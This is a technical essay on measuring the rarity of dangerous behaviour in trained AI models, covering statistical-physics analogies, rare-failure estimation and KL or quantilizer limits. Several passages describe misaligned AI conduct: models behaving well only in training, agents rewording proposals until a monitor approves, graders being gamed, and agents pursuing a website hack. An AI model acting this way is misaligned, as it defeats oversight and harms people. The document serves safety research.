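When a single error can cause the harm, correlation between errors makes the harm less likely. Suppose each of the 10,000 errors has a probability of 1 in 100. If the errors were independent, the average predictor would make 100 of them, and only about 2 in 10⁴⁴ predictors would make none. If one flaw produced all the errors and 1% of predictors had it, the other 99% would make none. The flawed 1% would make all 10,000, which is far more common than it would be if the errors were independent.

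A shared flaw is also easier to find during training. If it affects 1% of safety questions, a random sample of 1,000 such questions has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing it, and correcting one error may correct the rest. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it was unrelated to the original training. Rao's result about answer lengths is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from such quick recoveries.

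Training can't reveal a flaw that acts only in circumstances the training questions don't cover. Domingues and colleagues cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some attempted remedies left models that passed standard tests but misbehaved in a particular context.

### A measurement that would settle it

Researchers could test for shared causes by training many small predictors with LawZero's method, each from a different random start, and keeping those whose losses fall within one narrow range. They would give every predictor the same safety questions, with known answers, and record which questions it gets dangerously wrong. For each number j, they would calculate the share of predictors that get all j questions in a set dangerously wrong, averaged over randomly chosen sets of j questions.

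If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1 in 100, the share of predictors that are wrong on every question falls by a factor of 100 with each extra question. If one predictor in 1,000 has a shared flaw that makes it wrong on all of them, the share falls from 1% for one question to 0.11% for two and 0.10% for three, then stays almost level. Among 100,000 predictors, about 100 would be wrong on any three questions, compared with 0.1 on average under independence. The level where the share stops falling estimates the fraction of predictors with the flaw, and therefore the size of R_shell for a harm that needs all of those errors.

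A sample of this size would miss a flaw found in one predictor in a billion. To look for rarer flaws, researchers could search inside a predictor for directions that lower many of its risk estimates at once, then push along each direction and measure the loss. If the loss rises sharply before the guardrail starts to pass harmful messages, predictors with that flaw belong to a higher loss band. If the loss hardly rises, accurate predictors can have the flaw too.

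Finding that a flaw is possible does not show how often training produces it. To estimate C_bad, researchers would have to compare the flaw's frequency among trained predictors with its frequency among randomly initialized ones in the same band. This comparison would require the sampling methods described earlier, and none of the emergent misalignment experiments made it.

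## Where the comparison with statistical mechanics fails

The sampling methods that could help estimate C_bad come from physics. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) matches a network's loss with energy, its weights with microscopic particles, and the randomness of training with temperature. If the match were close enough, the explanation of why a gas fills its box might also explain why training produces safe networks.

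The gas argument needed the seven conditions in the earlier checklist. It also relied on two facts that are obvious for a gas: physicists can describe the outcome they care about with quantities such as density, and a gas doesn't pursue goals. The table applies all nine conditions to trained networks.

| Condition | Trained networks | Effect on the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is definite and chosen in advance | The initialization distribution meets this | None, but nobody has shown that danger is rare by this measure |
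| The dynamics preserve the measure | Not met | Removes one justification |
| No few parts matter much | Often not met | Fatal to the astronomically small figures |
| Exceptions are rare in the relevant macrostate | Unknown for loss bands | Fatal if false |
| Nearly all starts soon reach equilibrium | Mostly not met | Removes one justification |
| Preparation does not favour the exceptions | A fresh random start meets this, but a pretrained one may not | A pretrained start needs its own estimate |
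| Observation ends before rare states turn up | Depends on how people use the system | Can be fatal to claims about long use |
| Macroscopic variables define the outcome | Not met for "safe" | Fatal to deriving safety from physical quantities |
| The system does not search for rare states | Capable policies fail this | Fatal if we count outcomes, but not if we count networks |

### Training contracts volume

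The motion of a gas preserves volume in phase space, but gradient descent shrinks volume in parameter space. Near a minimum, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. If a million directions have curvature 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, a single step multiplies the volume by 0.999 to the power of a million, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

A tiny set of networks can therefore receive most of the training runs. Write F for the map that takes starting weights to finished weights, with the order of the data fixed. The chance of finishing in the dangerous set D is then

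ν(D) = μ(F⁻¹(D)),

the share of starting points that lead to D. For a gas, Liouville's theorem makes this equal to μ(D). For a network, the two can be very different. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the loss has identical minima at −0.5 and 0.5. Half of the runs finish within a millionth of 0.5, although only one starting weight in a million lies that close.

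Comparing weights only within the same loss band removes much of this problem. Half of the starting weights with very low loss are near 0.5, and so are half of the finished weights, so training does not increase the share near 0.5 within the band. The contraction that matters for LawZero's theorem favours some networks over others with the same loss.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies this second kind using Langevin dynamics, the noisy form of training mentioned earlier. The noise has equal strength in every direction. In the limit Larsson analyses, it is too weak to push the weights away from zero loss but still moves them among the zero-loss networks. One case of the main example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. By a heuristic calculation, weights that start on the x-axis wander along it until they meet the y-axis,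 then stay on the y-axis forever. All the probability therefore ends up on the y-axis, even though both axes fit the data equally well.

In this example, the pull is toward the region with more low-loss volume. At y = 1 the loss stays below 10⁻⁸ for x up to 0.01, but at x = 1 it does so only for y up to 0.0001, so the low-loss region is much wider near the y-axis than near the x-axis. If the dangerous networks lay near the y-axis, they would dominate the low-loss bands and R_shell would be large even before training. Larsson's result requires even noise and a very smooth loss function, and Larsson has not proved that the full process converges to the limit.

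The safety argument can therefore still work without volume preservation, but someone has to establish a cap on enrichment to replace the guarantee that volume preservation gives physicists.

### Whether training reaches equilibrium

A physical system at constant temperature T settles into the *Gibbs distribution*, where a state with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). If training settled into this distribution with loss as the energy, something like the strong volume hypothesis would be true, and LawZero would have its cap on enrichment.

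*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes stochastic gradient descent as formally a sampler of this kind, whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size (the number of examples per step). This assumes that batches are much smaller than the dataset and that the noise changes slowly as the weights change.

The comparison also requires the noise in training to be equally strong in every direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, assumed that training has a unique steady state and proved that the loss acts as its energy only if the noise meets this condition. They then measured the noise in small image classifiers and found that it acted in only 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions.

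Uneven noise can greatly change the steady state. In the earlier example of a valley with one steep and one flat direction, even noise spreads the weights ten times as far in the flat direction. Noise proportional to the curvature spreads them equally far in both directions. Huang and Deng report that the noise in training tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest, though how closely it follows the curvature varies.

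Chaudhari and Soatto also found that the weights keep moving in loops after training has settled. They trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and saved its weights after each pass. The weights showed slow, repeating movements that random noise alone would not produce. The distribution of the weights can stay steady during these movements, much as the water in a stirred cup keeps turning while its level stays the same. But physicists' equilibrium formulas don't apply to such a system without changes.

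The best recent evidence for an equilibrium comes from small networks trained at a constant learning rate. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers for 1.6 million steps, then estimated the average loss U and the entropy S of the weights. For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature T at which the observed state minimized U − TS. In a network too small to memorize its training data, such a temperature existed across a wide range of learning rates and rose with the learning rate, as the physical picture predicts. At the smallest learning rates, the network had not settled by the end of training. A larger network with a low learning rate kept moving towards a single minimum, and its temperature fell towards zero.

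A follow-up paper, *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025), extends the analogy by treating weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) as pressure and half the squared length of the weight vector as volume. A network with 43,692 weights followed the ideal gas law closely, except when the learning rate and weight decay were both high. A second thermodynamic relation, which links entropy to these two settings, held to within about 3%. But because the noise was uneven, the "energy" was an unknown function instead of the loss. Developers also rarely keep the learning rate constant. They usually lower it during training, which Huang and Deng compare to a liquid freezing into glass before it can reach equilibrium.

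### How long equilibrium would take

Langevin dynamics has the Gibbs distribution as its equilibrium, but it can take far too long to reach it. *Efficient Bayesian Sampling with Langevin Birth-Death Dynamics* (2025) explains that the expected time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height. A barrier 10 times the temperature multiplies the time by about 22,000, and a barrier 100 times the temperature multiplies it by about 10⁴³. The time can also grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, according to *On the Hardness of Sampling from Mixture Distributions via Langevin Dynamics* (2024).

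*Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models* (2026) analyses a problem with two mirror-image regions. The dynamics settles quickly within either region, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, but takes exponentially long to move between them. The process therefore soon reaches a mixture of the two regional equilibria, in proportions that depend on where it started. If one region contained all the dangerous networks, full equilibrium would put half of the runs there, but the actual share could be anything from almost none to almost all. A developer could not tell from the loss levelling off whether the runs had reached full equilibrium or only such a mixture.

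Training may cross barriers more easily than this. Huang and Deng cite theoretical work by Mori and colleagues in which the escape time varies with the learning rate as a power law, not exponentially. Researchers have also found that low-loss paths often connect networks from separate training runs, so training could avoid some barriers if it found such paths among millions of dimensions.

Even an arbitrarily small amount of noise can matter. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that noise-free training and a Bayesian posterior with vanishing noise can end in different states. Similarly, a ball in the shallower of two valleys stays there forever if there is no noise, but with the slightest noise and unlimited time, it will nearly always be in the deeper one. Real training has some noise and a limited amount of time.

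This doesn't refute Theorem 5.26, which bounds the risk at every training step without assuming equilibrium. But if training reached equilibrium, we could calculate the enrichment from loss and volume alone. Without equilibrium, the enrichment may also depend on the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule and when training stops, so a cap on it has to hold for all of them.

### No physical variable for safety

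A physicist can check whether a gas has spread by measuring its density. Huang and Deng's dictionary of analogies has entries for loss, noise, flat and sharp minima, and network size, but none for safe behaviour.

Such variables may carry little information about a network's behavior. The networks in the ideal gas experiment are *scale-invariant*, which means that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. The "volume" in the gas law depends only on the length of the weight vector, so knowing it doesn't help predict what a particular network will do.

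Loss is more informative, but Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI safety* that two networks with the same low loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, and it kept doing so when the researchers put the coin somewhere else.

Levine proposes a one-dimensional version of this game as an open problem. The task is to calculate how often a trained network will move right instead of going to the coin. For linear policies, the answer depends on how the programmer encodes the input, and the random starting weights make no difference. For ordinary networks of finite width, nobody knows the answer, even with only two units in the hidden layer. We are a long way from a formula for the share of large language models that are safe.

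This means that safety can't be inferred from thermodynamic quantities. LawZero's theorem still holds because it defines danger using the honest posterior rather than physics. But nobody can compute that posterior, so the definition provides no way to measure danger as a gauge measures pressure.

### Gases do not search

Hardly any of a gas's microstates have every molecule in the left half of the box, but a person with a piston can put them all there. The person knows which state to aim for and acts to bring it about. A capable policy can also bring about rare states, because it can model its surroundings and choose actions for their effects.

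Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, which another AI agent rather than a human had given them. Almost no random string of commands would break into a website, but these agents chose theirs to pursue a goal.

Search therefore invalidates a safety argument that counts possible actions or futures, but not one that counts networks, because the dangerous set already includes any network whose search leads to harm, just as it includes harmful inner optimizers. However, we can't use the comparison with a gas to estimate how common such networks are, because no microstate of a gas searches.

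### What singular learning theory keeps

Despite these objections, one part of the analogy, the competition between energy and volume, still holds in a precise form in *singular learning theory*. This theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, leaves out the dynamics and describes a Bayesian learner with a prior over weights and n training examples.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory to compare regions of weight space. The *free energy* of a region is approximately

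F = n × L + λ × log n,

where L is the loss per example of the best network in the region and λ is the region's *learning coefficient*. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e⁻ᶠ, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes regions where only a small volume of weights does nearly as well as the best.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast that volume shrinks. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε raised to the power λ. With one weight and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. Each additional weight that adds its own squared term to the loss adds another 1/2 to λ. Levine's example of an exception is the loss a²b², which has two weights but a coefficient of only 1/2, because the loss is zero whenever either weight is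 zero. Neural networks have many such redundancies, so their coefficients can be far lower than half the number of weights. The log n term appears because n examples are enough to distinguish losses that differ by about 1/n, and the volume within 1/n of the best is roughly n to the power −λ.

Suppose a simple solution has a learning coefficient 50 lower than a complex one, but a loss that is higher by 0.01. The simple solution's free energy minus the complex one's is

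0.01 × n − 50 × log n.

Ignoring smaller terms, the simple solution has a higher posterior probability than the alternative as long as n/log n is less than 5,000, where n is the number of examples. The two are equally probable at about 54,500 examples.

| Examples | Difference in free energy | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −360.5 | About 10¹⁵⁷ to 1 for the simple solution |
| 50,000 | −41.0 | About 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1 for the simple solution |
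| 60,000 | +49.9 | About 5 × 10²¹ to 1 for the complex solution |
| 100,000 | +424.4 | About 10¹⁸⁴ to 1 for the complex solution |

This is a typicality result, since on either side of the switch nearly all of the posterior belongs to one kind of solution. But the typical solution may not be the one the developers wanted. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine thousands of pages of instructions that together single out one aligned way of behaving. Following them exactly may require many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that satisfies most of them could be much simpler. With limited data, the posterior may then give more probability to the shortcut, even though the aligned solution has the lowest loss.

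The problem remains for rare situations even with modern training sets, which are much larger than 54,500 examples. For a language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, with each token counted as one example, a solution whose coefficient is lower by 50 is still favored if its extra loss is less than 50 × log(10¹³)/10¹³, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per token. A shortcut that adds one unit of loss on one token in ten billion meets this condition, because its extra loss averages 10⁻¹⁰ per token.

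The simple solution can also be the better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. During training, the networks first approached a simple solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training examples.

### Does the theory describe real training?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that training does not necessarily find the weights that are most probable under the posterior. Levine lists the relation between training and the posterior as an open problem, and adds that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one.

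The grid-world experiment in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* gives some support to the predicted order, from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate. The paper extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with *regret* (the reward an agent misses). In the experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese, which was most often in the top-left corner. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the corner, but passed through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. The first policy is the kind of simple, wrong solution that worries Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, although in this case further training removed it.

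*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a forum post, raises doubts about whether singular learning theory applies even to a Bayesian learner with a realistic network. The theory's free-energy formula holds in the limit of many examples for a network of fixed size. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to approach that limit is exponential in some power of the number of weights, which is more than any training set contains.

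The post also objects that the theory requires exact redundancies, which a tiny imperfection destroys. Suppose the loss is a²b² + 10⁻⁶(a² + b²). This has a single ordinary minimum, so the theorem gives a coefficient of 1. But with fewer than about a trillion examples, the volume shrinks almost as it would without the second term, and a coefficient near 1/2 gives better predictions. The learner never has enough data for the theorem's coefficient to be accurate.

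Two cases in the post suggest that the problem goes beyond small corrections. The first is networks that learn modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A different approximation, taken from physics, predicts their free energy well. It treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, and its leading term is unrelated to any region around a redundancy. In the second case, a large weight matrix is approximated by the product of two smaller ones. The theory works if some of the matrix's components are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the components shrink gradually without a clear gap, and according to the post, the theory then gets even the general form of the free energy wrong.

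The post still treats free energy and related measurements as useful, and objects mainly to explaining them all by redundancies. So the worked example's numbers may be wrong for a real network, but the trade-off between accuracy and volume does not depend on them. To use the trade-off as evidence of safety, developers would have to show that the safe solutions are both accurate and plentiful.

### Thermodynamic arguments for danger

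Some people on AI safety forums use thermodynamics to argue for the opposite conclusion. They reason that most possible futures are bad for humans, so a powerful system with arbitrary values will almost certainly steer towards a bad one. They say expecting anything else is like expecting a perpetual motion machine to work.

This argument fails several of the same conditions. Nobody has specified a measure on possible futures, let alone one that the course of events preserves. "Bad for humans" is no easier to define with physical quantities than "safe" is. A gas fills its box because nothing steers it, whereas a powerful AI system is concerning because it can steer events. Such a system could reach a rare future as easily as a common one, so the number of bad futures matters only if the probability that training produces a goal is proportional to the number of futures that satisfy it.

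A more mathematical version represents goals as directions in a space with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.01. An AI with a random goal would therefore care very little about what people want, but developers don't draw goals at random. Training could turn the system's goal towards what people want, or towards whatever its grader rewards, as seems to have happened in the o3 training run. Researchers can learn which way a training method pushes from experiments of that kind, but not from the angle between two random directions.

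## From rare networks to rare failures in use

People use one particular network, and they may use it a trillion times. Even if dangerous networks are rare, their risk depends on how often the network they use fails, which inputs it receives and how the surrounding system chooses among its outputs.

### Small rates at large scale

If a model acts dangerously in one output per billion, we should expect about 1,000 dangerous outputs in a trillion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At three billion outputs a day, a service reaches a trillion in 11 months. For a 99% chance that none of those outputs is dangerous, the rate of dangerous outputs would have to be about one in 10¹⁴.

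If an AI system produces three billion outputs a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs will recur about every eight hours. By contrast, Zermelo's objection that a gas must eventually return to the corner where it started doesn't matter in practice, because the wait is so long.

The expected number of failures is the same whether or not they are independent, but independence affects how they cluster. A developer usually runs many copies of one network with the same weights. If the copies always choose the most probable next word, an input that makes one fail makes them all fail. If they choose each word at random according to its probability, their answers differ, but every copy has the same raised chance of failing on that input. A thousand failures could therefore be spread over a year or all happen in one afternoon when an unusual phrase is in the news.

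Clustering of failures matters most when copies of a model check one another. Suppose a harmful action needs the approval of three copies, and each copy wrongly approves one in a billion such actions. If their errors were independent, all three would approve only one in 10²⁷. But the copies share their weights, so they may all err on the same actions, and the combined rate could still be one in a billion.

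### What testing can establish

Suppose a developer tests a model on n independent inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

A run of 30,000 tests without a failure supports a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. The rate of one in 10¹⁴ from the example above would take 300 trillion, which is 300 times the number of outputs the service produces in those 11 months.

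The rule assumes that the developer's judge catches every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that real inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If no input is more than C times as probable in real use as in testing, the density-ratio inequality gives a bound of 3C/n. But a user who finds one input that makes the model fail can send it every time, and then no value of C gives a useful bound.

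A model might also look for clues about whether it is in training or deployment, and behave well only in training. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests testing for this with a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in deployment. For example, the wide distribution might make each real input at least a millionth as probable as it is in deployment. A model that fails on one real input in 1,000 would then fail on at least one in a billion inputs from the wide distribution. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss failures that rare, so the suggestion depends on finding a better way to estimate their probability.

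Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limits of testing in 1993. They were concerned with software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be less than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Suppose we begin with no view about the failure rate, so that we treat all rates as equally plausible, and the program then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

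t/(t + s).

So however long the program has run without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same formula, a model that has produced a billion outputs without a failure has about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a trillion more without one.

To be more confident than this, an assessor needs good reasons for confidence before the test. A sound argument that dangerous networks are rare could provide those reasons, but it would not cover the single honest mistakes that Bengio and colleagues exclude from their result.

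### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some methods can estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to appear by chance. In *importance sampling*, researchers draw inputs from a different distribution that makes the failure common, then correct for the change. If a particular failing input has probability 10⁻⁹ in the original distribution and 0.1 in the new one, each appearance counts as 10⁻⁸ of a failure. The input appears in a tenth of the samples, so the average is the correct 10⁻⁹.

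Wu and Hilton tested this on language models with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by choosing each token independently, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. For the tokens they chose, the true probability of this was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

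Two forms of importance sampling did best. A third method recorded the network's final activations and split each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent, which turned 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate, but it does not need to find an input that causes the failure. For some systems, finding such an input is practically impossible even though the probability of failure is easy to estimate.

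The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates. They used a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Before the adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero because it found no input that produced the target. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods without the adjustment. There, the recombination method was the strongest of the older ones, though it overestimated the rarest probabilities. It assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which they need not be, and in this case the assumption made failures look more common than they were.

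Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through nine thresholds, the event has probability 10⁻⁹. At each stage the method discards the activations furthest from producing the target, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but its errors varied more between targets. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

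Even the "true" values are uncertain for probabilities this small. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their method can produce activations that no actual text would cause, and they don't offer its estimates as safety certificates. Nobody has shown that these results hold for large models, or for harms that unfold over many words.

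### Rare answers to ordinary-looking requests

A model that samples its words can also fail by chance, answering the same request safely thousands of times and then harmfully. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without using tricks to bypass the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always using the most probable word | 10,000 random answers |
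|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

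To estimate the rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe version of each model, which they made by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it did not directly check the smallest estimates, some of which were below 10⁻¹¹. Importance sampling can also underestimate a rate. If half of the harmful probability lay in a kind of answer that the unsafe version almost never gave, a typical estimate would be about half the true value.

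Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

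### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to use a small test to predict how bad the worst query would be in a much larger deployment. They measured each test query's probability of producing a harmful behaviour, even when no harmful answer had appeared, and extended the trend among the ten worst queries to the size of the deployment.

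The method uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

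Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

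The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer could not tell in advance which ones would be far off.

The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger scales but could not check this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, whereas real users change their queries as they learn what works.

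Angell and colleagues made their estimates for any harmful answer rather than a single harmful sentence, and again predicted the worst cases well. But their deployment set was only about twice as large as their test set. They also split the reworded requests between the two sets at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both.

### Choosing among outputs

Many systems generate several candidate answers and release the one with the highest score. If each of n candidates is dangerous with probability p, the released answer can be dangerous only if at least one candidate is, so

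probability of a dangerous answer ≤ n × p.

Choosing the best of 100 answers can raise a one-in-a-billion risk to at most one in 10 million. The actual risk comes close to this limit if dangerous answers get the highest scores.

The number n must include every candidate considered, so if an agent keeps rewording a harmful proposal until a safety monitor approves it, every attempt counts. If the monitor has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly approving each variant, the proposal has a 63% chance of getting through within a million attempts. An agent that compares every plan with 10 steps and 100 options per step chooses from 10²⁰ plans, so the limit is useless even if only one plan in a billion is dangerous.

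Jessica Taylor turned a limit on selection into a design in a 2016 paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would take, and ranks them by how useful they seem. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the base distribution's relative probabilities. Since that part of the distribution had total probability q, scaling it up to one multiplies each probability by 1/q. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the result,

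Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where D(a) is the base probability of an action and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the consequence for costs. Choosing from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much, on average, as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

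Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in one sense. If all we know about a hidden harm is that its average under the base distribution is below some limit, no other strategy that keeps the worst-case harm as low has higher expected usefulness.

The guarantee requires that large hidden benefits can't offset hidden harms. Carey shows that it fails when there is no limit to how much good an action can do in ways the designers' stated objective leaves out. People's actions might then have acceptable results on average only because a few of them do enormous unrecognized good, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the good ones.

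Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals, including one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three. On the robot task, choosing from the top 1% of demonstrations also did much better than plain imitation. On the other two, a video pinball game and a car that has to climb a hill, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

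According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and Bengio's Go example shows why. If the program ranks moves correctly, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% plays a good move every time and wins every game. Each move stays within the limit of 100, but over 100 moves the factor can reach 100¹⁰⁰. For harms that take many steps, the limit has to apply to the whole plan.

### Average limits and worst-case limits

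Developers often keep reinforcement learning from changing a language model too much by limiting its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. If π is the new policy and β the original, the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the new policy's outputs and measured in nats. Limiting it controls rare events much less strictly than limiting the largest density ratio.

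Suppose the original model produces a dangerous output with probability 10⁻⁹, and the new policy produces one with probability x. Grouping all outputs into "dangerous" and "other" can't increase the divergence, so

KL(π‖β) ≥ x ln(x/10⁻⁹) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − 10⁻⁹)).

At x = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × 20.03, or 10.01, and the second is −0.35. The total is 9.67 nats, so a limit of 10 nats permits a danger probability of one half. The maximum is about 52%. A policy reaches it by scaling up the probabilities of all dangerous outputs by one factor and scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs by another.

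Suppose instead that no output may become more than e¹⁰ times as probable as before. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,026, the dangerous outputs can have a total probability of at most 22,026 × 10⁻⁹, or about 2 in 100,000. The table repeats both calculations for other limits.

| Limit | Highest danger probability if the average log-ratio is limited | Highest danger probability if every log-ratio is limited |
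|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 10 | 52% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 97% | 49% |

The same divergence can therefore come with very different risks. Choosing the best of n answers gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats when no two answers tie, which is about 10 nats for n = 60,000. But choosing the best of 60,000 answers can raise the probability of danger to at most 6 in 100,000.

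Training often subtracts a penalty for divergence from the reward instead of setting a fixed limit. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy then multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r), where r is the output's reward divided by the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. If r is 25 higher for the one-in-a-billion dangerous outputs than for all others, their relative weight becomes 10⁻⁹ × e²⁵, or about 72, and the policy produces them about 99% of the time. If r never differs by more than 10 between outputs, the density ratio never exceeds e¹⁰, and the stricter limit applies. These results hold only for the exact optimum, which real training may not reach.

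### Staying close to an imitator

These calculations assume that the original model seldom does anything dangerous. In practice, that model is usually trained to imitate people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to the model may not keep it close to how people behave.

Training heavily penalizes an imitator for giving a low probability to things people do, but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to things they never do. If the imitator takes an action once in 10,000 times that people never take, this adds only about 0.0001 nats to the divergence of the people from the imitator. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

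Reinforcement learning can then exploit these small probabilities. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator with a description-length prior over computer programs. They prove that for any program that models human behaviour, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, then pursues the reward by any means. Until that event, both programs fit the data equally well, so the data can't reduce the second program's weight relative to the first. If the extra instructions take 14 bits, the second program has at least 1/16,384 of the first one's weight. A policy can then switch to pursuing the reward while adding at most 9.7 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator over its whole lifetime.

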